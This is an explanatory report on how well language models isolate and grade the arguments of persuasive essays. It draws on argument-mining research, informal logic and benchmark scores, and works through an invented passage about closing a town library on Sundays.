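# Can language models isolate and grade the core argument of a long rhetorical essay?

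## What it means to isolate and to grade an argument

In logic, an argument is a claim that a writer wants readers to accept, together with the reasons offered for it, which are called premises. Persuasive essays contain arguments, but they also contain stories, jokes, repetition and appeals to pity or anger, which can make up most of the text in a long essay. Since antiquity, teachers of rhetoric have puzzled over how the two kinds of material fit together. Computer scientists study a version of this problem called argument mining, the automatic extraction of claims, premises and the links between them from text. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Argument Mining*, date the field's rapid growth to about 2013. The practical reason they give is that mapping the argument of even a fairly short text in detail can take a human analyst hundreds of hours.

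Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to remove that burden. Anyone can paste in an essay, ask what it argues and whether the argument is good, and get fluent answers.

Isolating an argument means stating its main claim and the main reasons given for it. Grading it means judging whether those reasons support the claim. A model can succeed at one task and fail at the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, the philosopher J. Anthony Blair divides the study of everyday reasoning in the same way, into methods for extracting arguments from the exchanges in which they occur and methods for assessing their strength. Extraction has to come first, because a grader who starts from the wrong claim will grade an argument the essay doesn't make. If the essay's argument is bad, the extractor should report it without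 repairing it.

### A passage with its parts marked

Here is a short piece of invented rhetoric about a town library.

> My grandmother worked six days a week at the mill and learned to read on the seventh, in the back room of the Mill Road library, with her coat on because the boiler had failed. She carried her first ticket in her purse until she died. Now the council wants to lock that building on Sundays. That is a splendid plan. Who ever had time to read on a day off? Sunday is when people come. They come in the rain, they come with their children, they come with their homework, and they come on Sunday. Last year the library's own door counter recorded more visitors on Sundays than on any other two days of the week combined. Sunday, I say again, is when people come. I still have the ticket. If Mill Road must close one day a week, that day should not be Sunday.

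| Words in the passage | Part | What an extractor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The grandmother, the boiler, the ticket | Story | Nothing, on a first reading |
| "Now the council wants to lock that building on Sundays" | Background | The proposal that the writer opposes |
| "A splendid plan: who ever had time to read on a day off?" | Irony | The reverse of the literal sense: the plan is a bad one |
| "Sunday is when people come", with its echoes | Repeated point | One statement, once |
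| The door counter | Real reason | All of it |
| "If Mill Road must close one day a week..." | Main claim | All of it |
| Nowhere on the page | Unstated assumption | A library that must close one day a week should choose a day when fewer people use it |

The core argument is the main claim with the reasons without which the case for it fails. Here it takes three lines:

- Premise: last year Sundays brought in more visitors than any other two days combined.
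- Unstated premise: a library that must close one day a week should choose a day when fewer people use it.
- Claim: Mill Road should not close on Sundays.

Informal logicians call this kind of rewriting "standardizing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informal logic, it involves discarding digressions and repetition, restating rhetorical questions as plain statements, clarifying vague wording, and supplying components that the writer left out. The library passage requires all four. A reader who skipped restating rhetorical questions and took "a splendid plan" literally would conclude that the writer agrees with the council.

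Repetition misleads less obviously. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle gives the example of Nireus, a minor figure whom Homer names at the start of three successive lines and then never mentions again. A man's name comes up often when there is much to say about him, so listeners who hear a name repeatedly assume they have heard much about the man. Repeating "Sunday is when people come" works the same way. The door counter supports this claim, and the claim supports the main one, so it is an intermediate step in the argument. The second and third statements of it are padding, because they add no new claim, reason or evidence.

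### The step from the reason to the claim

The passage doesn't explain why a busy Sunday counts against closing on Sunday. Readers fill that in for themselves, which Aristotle thought was normal. In his example, a speaker can show that Dorieus won a crown just by mentioning that he won at the Olympic games, since everybody knows the prize is a crown. Logicians call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme.

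The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the missing part its own role in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He imagined someone who makes an assertion and then has to answer a challenger. *Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) explains the resulting scheme through the questions the challenger might ask. Toulmin's own example is about a man called Harry.

| Component | The challenger's question | Harry | The library |
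|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What are you asserting? | Harry is a British subject | Mill Road should not close on Sundays |
| Grounds | What do you have to go on? | He was born in Bermuda | The door counter's figures |
| Warrant | How do you get there? | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | A public service that must drop a day should drop one that few people use |
| Qualification | How firmly does that hold? | Presumably | Other things being equal |
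| Rebuttal | When would it fail? | Neither parent is British, or Harry has changed nationality | Sunday staffing costs far more, or Sunday's visitors could easily come on Saturday |
| Backing | Why trust the warrant? | The British Nationality Acts | The library's duty to serve as many residents as it can |

In the library column, the writer supplied only the first two rows.

Hitchcock objects to treating a warrant as an unstated premise and adding it to the list, as an older school of logicians would and the three-line version above does. His objection affects how anyone could mark a model's answer. People who look for a missing premise assume that there is one right sentence to find. They usually follow the principle of charity, which favours the reading that makes the argument most credible, often by adding the weakest premise that connects the others to the conclusion. For the library,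 that premise would be "if Sundays are busiest, Mill Road should not close on Sundays", which only restates the step. A warrant is a general rule, and several rules of different breadth would license the same step, such as one about libraries, one about public services, or one about anything with opening hours. Hitchcock finds it more useful to ask whether any such rule is well established, which he classes as a question of evaluation.

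If he is right, identifying the warrant belongs partly to isolating the argument and partly to grading it. A test designer can handle this by accepting any wording of the rule that licenses the writer's step and leaving the question of whether the rule is true to the grading stage. Hitchcock also tested the distinction between grounds and warrant on 50 arguments from a random sample of scholarly books, and had trouble with only one. He was defending the distinction, so his result may favor it, but it counters the critics' claim that the two are indistinguishable in practice.

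Language models can identify the unstated premises of a short argument fairly well. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) built a system that prompts a model to find an argument's components, then its conclusions, then the premises for each conclusion, and finally any implicit premises. They ran it with three OpenAI models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini) on 42 textbook arguments, which were on average less than half as long as the library passage. Two annotators gave the implicit premises it produced a mean score of 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 3. The system could not handle arguments whose conclusion was unstated, as it often is in rhetorical essays.

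### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

Grading an argument requires a standard. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed existing theories of argument quality and derived a taxonomy of 15 dimensions, grouped into three families. According to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), researchers adopt this taxonomy more often than any other.

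The logical family of criteria concerns cogency. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) defines a cogent argument as one whose premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. A grader of the library passage would ask whether the door counter is reliable (it may count the same child more than once), whether visitor numbers bear on the choice of closing day, and whether they are enough to justify that choice when the writer has left out costs.

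Effectiveness is how persuasive an argument is. Its five parts are the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of tone, and arrangement. The library passage does well on effectiveness because it opens with a person, ends with its claim, and makes clear what the writer wants.

Reasonableness covers whether the other side could accept the argument as a fair contribution to the wider debate, whether it helps towards agreement, and whether it deals with the objections. The passage is poor on this count because the council presumably has a reason for wanting to close on Sundays, most likely money, and the writer never mentions it.

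These families can vary independently. If we delete the sentence about the door counter, the grandmother, the irony and the repetition of "Sunday" all remain, so a rater could reasonably leave the effectiveness score unchanged. But cogency falls sharply, because the only remaining support for "Sunday is when people come" is repetition and the example of one grandmother. Keeping only the door counter and the claim preserves the cogency but removes most of the charm. As Cohen (2001) says, neither rhetorical effectiveness nor logical validity entails the other. Comparing two versions of a text that differ in only one respect is called a paired test, and it is the most direct way to learn whether a grader is responding to the reasons or to the style.

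Human experts do not apply the taxonomy very consistently. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that when three experts scored 320 posts from online debate sites, their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Overall quality, the fifteenth dimension, is each rater's own weighting of the other fourteen, and it correlated with effectiveness as well as cogency and reasonableness. A user who asks a model for one overall grade therefore has not specified which kind of quality to reward, and a model that gives extra marks for a moving story may only be grading as the experts did.

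### When the story is part of the case

So far we have treated the grandmother as padding. There is a serious case that this is a mistake, and that the whole project of separating an argument from its rhetoric rests on it.

Aristotle can be cited for both sides. Early in *Rhetoric*, he complains that other teachers of the subject focus on stirring up pity and anger, which have nothing to do with the facts. He compares moving a judge this way to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. A chapter later, he lists three means of persuasion that a speech itself provides: the speaker's character, the audience's feelings, and proof. He says character may be almost the most effective of the three, especially where certainty is impossible and opinions differ, as they do on most subjects that people write essays about. He also treats examples as a form of proof. A speaker who recalls that Peisistratus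 and Theagenes each asked for a bodyguard and then made himself a despot is arguing that Dionysius, who now wants a bodyguard, plans to do the same. The speaker need not state the general principle that connects these cases.

In the library passage, the grandmother worked six days a week and had only the seventh for learning to read. Her story may carry its own warrant, that a public library owes something to people who can come on no other day. This is an argument from fairness, and it would hold even if the door counts were wrong. An extractor who left out the story would lose the better half of the case.

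Scholars disagree about how far Aristotle would accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, some hold that character and emotion mostly help a speaker get the arguments across, while others hold that each means of persuasion must itself give the audience good grounds for its conviction. On the second reading, an appeal to emotion can be a reason in its own right.

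A reader can still ask which statements the conclusion depends on. One test is to remove a detail and check whether someone who accepted everything else would have less reason to accept the claim. Removing the coat, the boiler and the purse leaves the claim as well supported as before, but removing the six-day week takes away a line of support. The story is a digression, a passage that leaves the line of argument, but it contains a premise that can be stated plainly: "some people can use the library only on Sundays." A grader can then assess that premise. One millworker two generations ago is thin evidence about who uses Mill Road today, and this weakness is much easier to see without the story's other details. An appeal to the writer's character can often be restated the same way, as a premise that the writer is in a position to know.

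Aristotle comes close to making the reply himself when he discusses how to arrange a speech. He writes that a speech needs only two parts, the statement of the case and its proof.

Accepting the reply means giving up the shortcut of treating stories as padding because they are stories. The reply works best where the essay makes a claim that a reader could accept or reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informal logic describes theorists who regard emotion or narrative as a way of arguing in its own right, and for them a list of premises may leave out the argument itself. An essay meant only to make readers feel what a closed library is like would lose a good deal in a three-line version. Readers may also be tempted to supply better reasons than the writer gave. They are then steelmanning the argument rather than isolating it, where steelmanning means building the strongest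 version of a view that its holders would still accept as theirs.

Graders can also assess an argument's use of emotion. For *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) collected 1,176 pairs of an argument and a context, some real and some altered by language models, and had people rate how far the context justified the argument's emotional appeal. Two criteria were most closely associated with the overall rating: whether the strength of the emotion matched the seriousness of the situation, and whether the appeal was socially acceptable. Raters did not always reject an appeal that lacked logical support, nor did they automatically mark down a strongly emotional one. When Chen and Eger gave the task to two recent models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, the models' ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones. That experiment was small and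 neither model was the strongest available, but the findings suggest that telling a model to ignore emotion would be too crude, and that a model told to weigh emotion properly may do it badly.

### How researchers score a model's answers

Researchers check an extraction by comparing it with a human answer key, and they report three numbers. Suppose the key for the library passage lists the claim, the door counter and the unstated assumption. If a model returns the claim, the door counter, the boiler and the ticket, two of its four items are right.

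Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, here 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the key that the model found, here 2/3 = 0.67. A model could get perfect recall on the stated items by copying out the whole passage, and high precision by naming only the claim, so researchers combine the two in the F1 score, which is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57

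Pirozelli and colleagues report that, on their textbook arguments, the system found the components with a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.76, and picked the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Some of the lost points were hardly errors, because the system often merged two sentences that the answer key kept apart, with no change in meaning. Precision, recall and F1 all depend on what the scorer accepts as a match, and a rule that requires the key's exact words can count a sensible reading as a failure.

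The key has its own uncertainty, because it comes from human readers who do not always agree. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each mark 30 of 100 sentences as premises. They agree on 20 premises and on 60 sentences that are not premises, so the observed agreement is 0.80. If each had marked 30 sentences at random, they would still agree on about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of the sentences. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

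Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare, and the core argument of a long rhetorical essay may occupy very few sentences. If two readers each mark 5 sentences in 100 and have none in common, they agree on 90% of the sentences, but kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The low score makes some sense, since the readers agreed only about the padding. But with so few marks, a single shared sentence would change kappa a lot, and Pirozelli and colleagues left it out of their results because it is unreliable on lopsided scores.

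Grading needs a different procedure, and researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or rank texts. In the simplest set-up, the prompt contains the text, a description of the quality to be graded and a scale, and the model returns a number. The model can instead compare texts. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has the model compare pairs of arguments on the same topic for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, the same three families as above. The Bradley-Terry method can then turn the results into a ranking. It gives each text a strength and assumes that a text of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), so a text three times as strong as another should win three out of four comparisons between them.

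An LLM judge has its own biases. Li and colleagues describe a project in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decided whether passages fully answered a question. It agreed well with specialists overall, but it penalised rhetorical questions more harshly than people did. That bias could lower the grade of an essay that uses questions like "who ever had time to read on a day off?" They also warn of circularity, because scores for sufficiency were several points higher when GPT-4 both supplied the labels and did the evaluation than when an older kind of model did the evaluation.

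Researchers usually check a model judge by measuring how closely it agrees with human graders, which should be compared with how closely the graders agree with one another. The three experts who scored the debate posts for emotional appeal had an agreement of 0.26, so a model that agreed much more closely with any one of them would have learned that person's taste.

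## Marking claims and premises in student essays and online comments

The Argument-annotated Essays Corpus, a set of 402 short student essays, is the most widely used benchmark for finding claims and premises. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, picked the essays at random from essayforum.com, where students preparing for language tests post their writing for feedback. The average essay has five paragraphs, 18 sentences, and about 370 words and punctuation marks.

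The corpus has three labels for pieces of text and two for the links between them. Its "major claim" is what the previous section called the main claim. A "claim" is a point for or against the major claim.

| Label | What it marks | Number in the corpus | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major claim | The writer's position on the topic | 751 | 0.88 |
| Claim | A point for or against that position | 1,506 | 0.64 |
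| Premise | A reason for or against a claim or another premise | 3,832 | 0.83 |
| Support | A link from a premise to what it backs | 3,613 | 0.71 |
| Attack | A link from a premise to what it opposes | 219 | 0.74 |

Stab and Gurevych illustrate the labels with an essay they wrote themselves, whose major claim is that cloning is an important technology for humankind. One claim in its favour is that cloning will help people who need organ transplants. The premise that cloned organs will match the patient's tissue supports this claim, and a second premise, that doctors can grow the organs from the patient's own stem cells, supports the first. Stab and Gurevych also include a claim against cloning, that armies could misuse it, and attack that claim with the premise that such misuse is very unlikely.

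The kappa figures come from 80 essays that three annotators marked independently, following 31 pages of guidelines. They agreed well on the writer's position and on the premises, which are the lowest-level reasons, but less well on the claims in between. When one annotator marked a sentence as containing a claim, there was only a 52% chance that another did too, and a 31% chance that the other marked a premise. Claims are the main reasons for the writer's position, so people disagree about a central part of the core argument. A model may differ from the answer key on which statements are claims no more than a second human would.

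Other student writing is harder to annotate. For *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020), Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues asked three annotators to mark claims, premises and the links between them in 50 reviews that students had written of each other's business models. Agreement was 0.57 for the claims and premises and 0.49 for the links, on a measure closely related to kappa.

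### From raw text to an argument tree

A program that turns an essay into a diagram of its argument usually works in four steps:

1. Segment the text, by marking where each claim or premise begins and ends and leaving out the rest.
2. Label each segment as a major claim, claim or premise.
3. Link the segments, by deciding for each pair whether one is a reason for or against the other.
4. Find the root, the segment that others support and that supports nothing further.

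In this corpus, each body paragraph usually has its own claim as its root, and the major claim is the root of the whole essay. About a third of the text falls outside any segment, and much of that is scene-setting at the start of the essay or connecting phrases such as "in addition".

Stab and Gurevych's own program, which predates large language models, found the root of a paragraph partly by counting links. It gave each segment a score:

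claim score = (links in − links out + n − 1) / (all links + n − 1)

Here n is the number of segments in the paragraph. If a paragraph has four segments and three of them point to the fourth, the fourth scores (3 − 0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 1, and each of the others scores (0 − 1 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 1/3. The program combined these scores with its predicted labels and links, then chose the best-scoring tree in which each segment supported at most one other and the links formed no loops. Because the method favoured direct links to a likely claim, it tended to attach premises to the claim even when they supported another premise. The test essays contained 98 arguments in which one premise supports another, and the program correctly identified only 35% of them.

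Mistakes in segmenting carry through to every later step. Take two invented sentences in the style of a student essay:

> Libraries should open on Sundays because many people work the other six days. The mill, for example, runs from Monday to Saturday.

A correct analysis has three segments. The mill's timetable supports the statement that many people work six days, which supports the claim that libraries should open on Sundays. If the program misses the boundary before "because", the whole first sentence becomes one segment, which the labeller reasonably marks as a claim. The mill's timetable becomes the only premise, and the linker attaches it to that claim. Under exact matching, only one of the program's two segments matches any of the three correct ones, for an F1 of 0.40, and the program finds neither of the two links. A grader who saw only the resulting diagram would conclude that the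 writer wants libraries to open on Sundays because of a mill's timetable, and would mark the argument down for a gap that isn't in the text. One of Stab and Gurevych's three human annotators often made the same mistake, marking a whole sentence as a claim when it also contained a premise.

The segmenter can also pick out text that isn't part of the argument. The later steps have no label for "irrelevant", so if the grandmother's coat and the failed boiler from the library passage become segments, each must be labeled a claim or a premise. In the body paragraphs of Stab and Gurevych's test essays, 15 sentences contained no argument, and their program found claims or premises in 13 of them.

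### Scores on raw text and on pre-cut segments

Researchers now use language models for these steps, either by fine-tuning them (training them further on annotated essays) or by prompting them with instructions and perhaps a few examples. Many published scores don't cover the first step, finding the argument's parts, because the researchers give the model segments that people have already marked. Those scores measure only how well the model classifies the parts.

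Fine-tuned models can now mark where the segments of an argument begin and end about as well as people can. In *Argument Component Segmentation with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Caputo, Greco and La Cava (2026) trained three small open models released in 2024 to copy out an essay with a tag before and after each segment. The best of them, Mistral 7B, reached an F1 of 0.91, slightly above the 0.89 that Stab and Gurevych measured between human annotators.

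In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) had models segment and label text in one pass, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (2024) scored 0.89. They compared this with the same human figure of 0.89, but that figure is for segmenting alone, so the comparison doesn't show that the model labels as well as people do. They also merged major claims with claims, removing the distinction most needed to find the main claim. Their strict scoring ignored stretches of the essay that the model had miscopied, and the score fell to 0.85 when they realigned the text to include more of them.

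Two papers start from text already divided into segments. Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq (2025), in *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained open models from 2024 to label and link the segments. Yin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Argumentative Essay Understanding via TIDE*, prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, without training it. The model drafts its own marking criteria and revises them after comparing its answers with the answer key.

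| Step | What the model was given | Fine-tuned (F1) | Prompted (F1) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | Raw essay | 0.71–0.91 | 0.17–0.42 | Caputo and colleagues |
| Segment and label | Raw essay | 0.82–0.89 | 0.10–0.20 | Elguendouze and colleagues |
| Label | Segments cut by a model | 0.80–0.84 | | Caputo and colleagues |
| Label | Segments cut by people | 0.82–0.90 | | Cabessa and colleagues |
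| Label | Segments cut by people | | 0.60–0.83 | Yin and colleagues |
| Link | Pre-cut segments, one paragraph at a time | 0.79–0.84 | | Cabessa and colleagues |
| Link | Pre-cut segments, whole essay | 0.50–0.66 | | Cabessa and colleagues |
| Link and name the relation | Pre-cut, labelled segments, whole essay | | 0.37–0.44 | Yin and colleagues |
| Support or attack | Pre-cut segments with links, one paragraph at a time | 0.82–0.96 | | Cabessa and colleagues |

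The very low scores for prompting on raw text are weaker evidence against prompting than they appear, because the models were small (one was GPT-2, from 2019) and much of the loss came from poor copying. When Elguendouze and colleagues gave Llama 3 one example and asked it to tag an essay, it reproduced only 55% of the text faithfully. A model that miscopies the essay scores badly even if it identifies the argument correctly. DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.83 on pre-cut segments suggests that a stronger model can label claims and premises without special training. None of these papers prompted a leading 2026 model on raw essays, so the table doesn't show how well such a model would do.

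Linking is the weak step, and models do worse at it as the text gets longer. Cabessa and colleagues' two Llama 3 models scored about 0.81 when given one paragraph at a time, but 0.66 and 0.50 when given the whole essay. The lower score is little better than the 0.455 a program would get on Stab and Gurevych's test essays by labelling every pair unlinked. The measure averages the F1 for linked and unlinked pairs, and most pairs are unlinked. When Cabessa and colleagues added tags marking where each paragraph began and ended, both models scored about 0.77. The annotators had linked premises only within paragraphs, so the models could use the tags to rule out pairs that crossed paragraphs. The tags would not help in this way with an essay that sets up a point on the first page and uses it on the tenth.

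### Classifying one sentence at a time

The newest models in this literature were tested on a narrower task. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, on two collections. UKP consists of single sentences on eight disputed topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms, and the model must classify each sentence as for, against or no argument. Args.me consists of arguments from debate websites, each paired with a conclusion that it supports or opposes. GPT-5.2 classified 78.0% of the UKP items and 91.9% of the Args.me items correctly, averaged over four wordings of the prompt. Random guessing would score 33% on UKP and 50% on Args.me.

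GPT-5.2's scores rose to 80.4% and 92.4% when its final answer was the most common one across the four wordings, with ties going to the answer it rated as more certain. The same method helped the open model gpt-oss-120b more, raising it to 82.1% on UKP, ahead of GPT-5.2.

The most common error was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument. In the death penalty debate, 43% of the errors by the three models the researchers examined most closely were neutral statements labelled as opposition. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models link some topics with one side and fill in the expected stance. In sentences built around "but" or "although", models sometimes mistook the writer's concession for the conclusion. Models also failed to recognise some rhetorical questions. When one writer asked of school uniforms, "why should we force them to wear these garments anyway?", gpt-oss-120b classed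 the sentence as no argument. GPT-5.2 was better at inferring what a writer meant, but it still made mistakes on contrasts.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the original labels. Pietroń and colleagues had an annotator recheck 442 abortion items on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with those labels. The annotator agreed with the model on about 20% of them, mostly borderline cases. This was one person's judgement on one topic, and nobody rechecked the items where the model and the labels agreed, so it only roughly indicates how far the true score might be from 78%.

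A model's 78% accuracy on single sentences is much weaker evidence of how well it would handle a whole essay. In the single-sentence test, the researchers give the model the topic, the sentence and three possible answers. In an essay, the model has to work out what is at issue, which stretches of text matter and how they fit together. Five segments can form 625 (5⁴) different trees with one root, and ten can form a billion (10⁹). If a model were right about each segment 78% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 segments of an average student essay right about 2% of the time. A reader who wants only the core argument needs just a few of those segments, but the model still has to pick the right ones.

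Stance labels also omit most of an argument's structure. In the library passage, a perfect classifier would mark the mention of the door counter, both repetitions of "Sunday is when people come" and the closing sentence as opposed to Sunday closing. These labels would not show which sentence was the main claim, which was the evidence and which were padding.

### Long and heated comments

Online comments are closer to rhetorical essays in that their writers are often angry and seldom organise their points into paragraphs. *LLMs for Argument Mining* (Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2025) used more than 2,000 comments, written in 2014 or earlier, on six polarising topics: abortion, gay rights, gay marriage, marijuana, the Obama presidency and the words "under God" in the American Pledge of Allegiance. Each topic had a list of standard arguments, such as "abortion is a woman's right". The three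 tasks were to detect whether a comment used a given argument, copy out the passage that used it, and classify the comment as supporting or attacking it. The study tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B.

The researchers call the overall results strong, and they were on the third task, where GPT-4o distinguished support from attack with an F1 of 0.95 without being given examples. Detecting whether a comment used the argument at all was harder. The best prompted models scored 0.73 and a fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 0.76, compared with 0.44 for always giving the more common answer. When the models also had to classify the support or attack as explicit or implied, the best score was 0.59. The difference between explicit and implied matters more for essays, where much of the argument is implied.

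Scores for copying out the right passage were low, at 0.51 for the best prompted model and 0.54 for the fine-tuned one, but the measure counts shared words and so understates how well the models did. In one comment, the task was to find a passage expressing the argument that gay people should have equal rights. The sentence in the answer key was that it isn't our job to tell people what to do, and the model copied out a different one, that love is equal whoever the couple are. Both sentences express the argument, but the model scored 0.08 because the two share few words.

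Guida and colleagues then examined the errors of Gemini, the best prompted model overall. About two thirds of its detection errors were false positives, where it found an argument that the annotators had not. The share was 76% for arguments against the topic under debate, and 92% on abortion. On gay marriage, however, Gemini mostly missed the opposing arguments. Opinion counts from such a model would therefore be skewed by topic and by side.

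Many of the false positives came from comments with strong feeling and little reasoning. One writer called Obama "another Hitler" and complained that the media would not criticise him, and Gemini reported the argument that he was not eligible as a leader. Another wanted women who have abortions to lose their reproductive organs, and Gemini reported the argument that parents mistreat unwanted children. In both cases it reported a standard argument when the comment was only abuse. Heated language also led it to mistake implied attacks for explicit ones. A commenter who wrote that marriage is between a man and a woman implicitly rejected the argument that refusing gay couples the right to marry is discriminatory. Gemini classed this as an explicit attack, though the comment never mentions discrimination.

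The evidence about emotion is only suggestive. Guida and colleagues read 50 misclassified items for each task and noticed that many were emotional or sarcastic, but they don't report how often Gemini classified equally emotional comments correctly. Testing it on calm and angry versions of the same comment would show whether emotion causes the errors.

The effect of length is better documented. The comments that Gemini misclassified were significantly longer on average than those it classified correctly, and its extracted passages matched the key less well as comments grew (a correlation of −0.27). Length accounted for about 7% of the variation, which is a modest effect. But the analysis stopped at 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words, so it provides little evidence about an essay ten times as long.

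### Rebuilding the whole argument

Few systems try to turn raw text into a diagram that includes what the writer left unsaid. The system by Pirozelli and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, does this by asking a language model many small questions. The model lists the components, merges those that paraphrase one another, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and then picks the main conclusion.

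The system builds the diagram outwards from that conclusion. It identifies which components support or attack the conclusion, then does the same for each component it has just attached, until none of them has any further support. At each stage the model can choose only from unused components, which prevents circular reasoning. A further pass places any leftover components. Working in this order means the model doesn't have to judge the whole structure at once, the task at which Cabessa and colleagues' models did worst.

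Later prompts add distinctions that the student essay corpus doesn't have. One separates premises that work only in combination from those that each support the conclusion independently. Another separates attacking a statement from attacking the inference between statements, which logicians call an undercut. In Pirozelli and colleagues' example, someone infers from a wet lawn that it rained. A critic who replies that the lawn isn't wet denies the premise, while one who replies that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts the premise but challenges the inference. Objecting that the library's Sunday visitors could easily come on Saturday is also an undercut, since the door counter's figures could still be right.

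The worked example is a short argument about a college. A teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would drop out and the board doesn't want to lose their fees. Things could be different if academic merit came first, but the director has said that the budget does. The system extracted six statements and added two more: that the board will act to stop students failing, and that the teacher has to follow the board's wishes. Both additions are useful because someone disputing the argument might well start with them. The rewording was less careful. The writer said that things "could" be different if merit took precedence, but the system changed this to "would". A grader working from the diagram would therefore assess a slightly stronger claim than the writer made.

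Pirozelli and colleagues tested the system on the textbook arguments described in the previous section. They also converted its diagrams into the simpler labels of existing benchmark collections, none of which records unstated premises, and they describe its performance there as reasonable. Neither test included a long rhetorical essay. The step that merges paraphrases would matter most in an essay that keeps returning to the same point, but a textbook argument of a few sentences contains little to merge.

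### Essays that state their thesis openly

Student essays of this kind follow a plan that teachers recommend. The writer gives an opinion in the introduction, defends it with one or two points per paragraph and repeats it in the conclusion. Stab and Gurevych tested how well this plan predicts the labels by writing a rule that uses only position. It labels the last segment of the introduction and the first segment of the conclusion as major claims, the first segment of each body paragraph as a claim, and the remaining body segments as premises. The rule scored 0.76 on labelling, compared with 0.83 for their full program and 0.87 for human annotators. A language model that scores well on this corpus may therefore have learned much about layout, which would not help it with an essay that opens with a story and states its thesis on the last page. The corpus also offers almost no practice at ignoring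 digressions, since the 80 test essays had only 15 body-paragraph sentences without any argument.

Scores fall on less orderly writing. Elguendouze and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 0.89 on student essays, 0.71 on transcripts of American presidential debates, and 0.56 on web discussions of education. Genre may not explain the whole drop, because they trained a separate model for each collection, and the web collection has only 733 claims and premises, compared with 6,089 in the essays.

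Caputo and colleagues tested models on a genre they had not been trained on. Models trained on student essays scored 0.68 to 0.79 at segmenting medical abstracts, while models trained on the abstracts scored only 0.21 to 0.29 on the essays. Some of what a model learns from student essays therefore carries over to another genre, so it is learning more than their layout. But medical abstracts, like student essays, are orderly and literal, and a model could do well on both without being able to follow an essayist who argues by irony or anecdote.

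Stab and Gurevych told their annotators to read the whole essay and identify its topic and the writer's position before marking anything, because an earlier study had shown that this improved agreement. Students make that first step easy with phrases such as "I strongly believe that". But a program that works by marking spans of text cannot return a thesis the writer never states. A language model could state it in its own words, but a scorer would then have to judge whether those words captured what the writer meant.

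## Naming the main argument of an opinion essay

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, had a language model state in its own words the main arguments of nearly 1,500 published opinion essays. They needed these arguments to find out whether language models make a narrower range of arguments than people do.

Kim and colleagues took 1,039 essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that invited several writers to answer the same question and ended in 2018. These essays have a median length of 352 words. They took another 448 essays from replies in 61 Boston Review forums, with a median length of about 1,150 words. Five models that were among the leading ones in spring 2026 (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

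### One sentence per essay

The extractor was Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model from December 2025, set to use very little step-by-step reasoning. It received the debate question and the essay, with instructions to state the "single central claim the essay makes in response to the debate question" in one sentence and to list the sub-arguments, meaning distinct claims that support the main one.

One of the researchers then checked a random sample of 30 human essays. All 30 main arguments matched the essays, all 134 sub-arguments were present in the text, and the researcher found no important ones missing. In a separate check of 50 sub-arguments, 47 clearly matched passages in the essays and the other three were light paraphrases.

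This is good evidence that a model seldom misreports the thesis of a short opinion essay. If Gemini got 10% of theses wrong, it would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time. But with an error rate of 5%, it would get all 30 right about 20% of the time, so the sample is too small to show that errors are rare enough to ignore.

Gemini also doesn't seem to have replaced the writers' theses with the obvious answer to the question. About two thirds of the main arguments it extracted from the New York Times essays resembled no other human argument in the same debate. If Gemini had defaulted to the obvious answer, it would have produced many more duplicates.

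The checker saw Gemini's answer before deciding whether it was right, which makes agreement more likely. A reader who has just seen a plausible thesis may find it in the essay, even if they would have written a different one on their own. Comparing a model's answers with labels people have already made is a harder test. For example, in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), models found more claims per sentence than the human annotators did.

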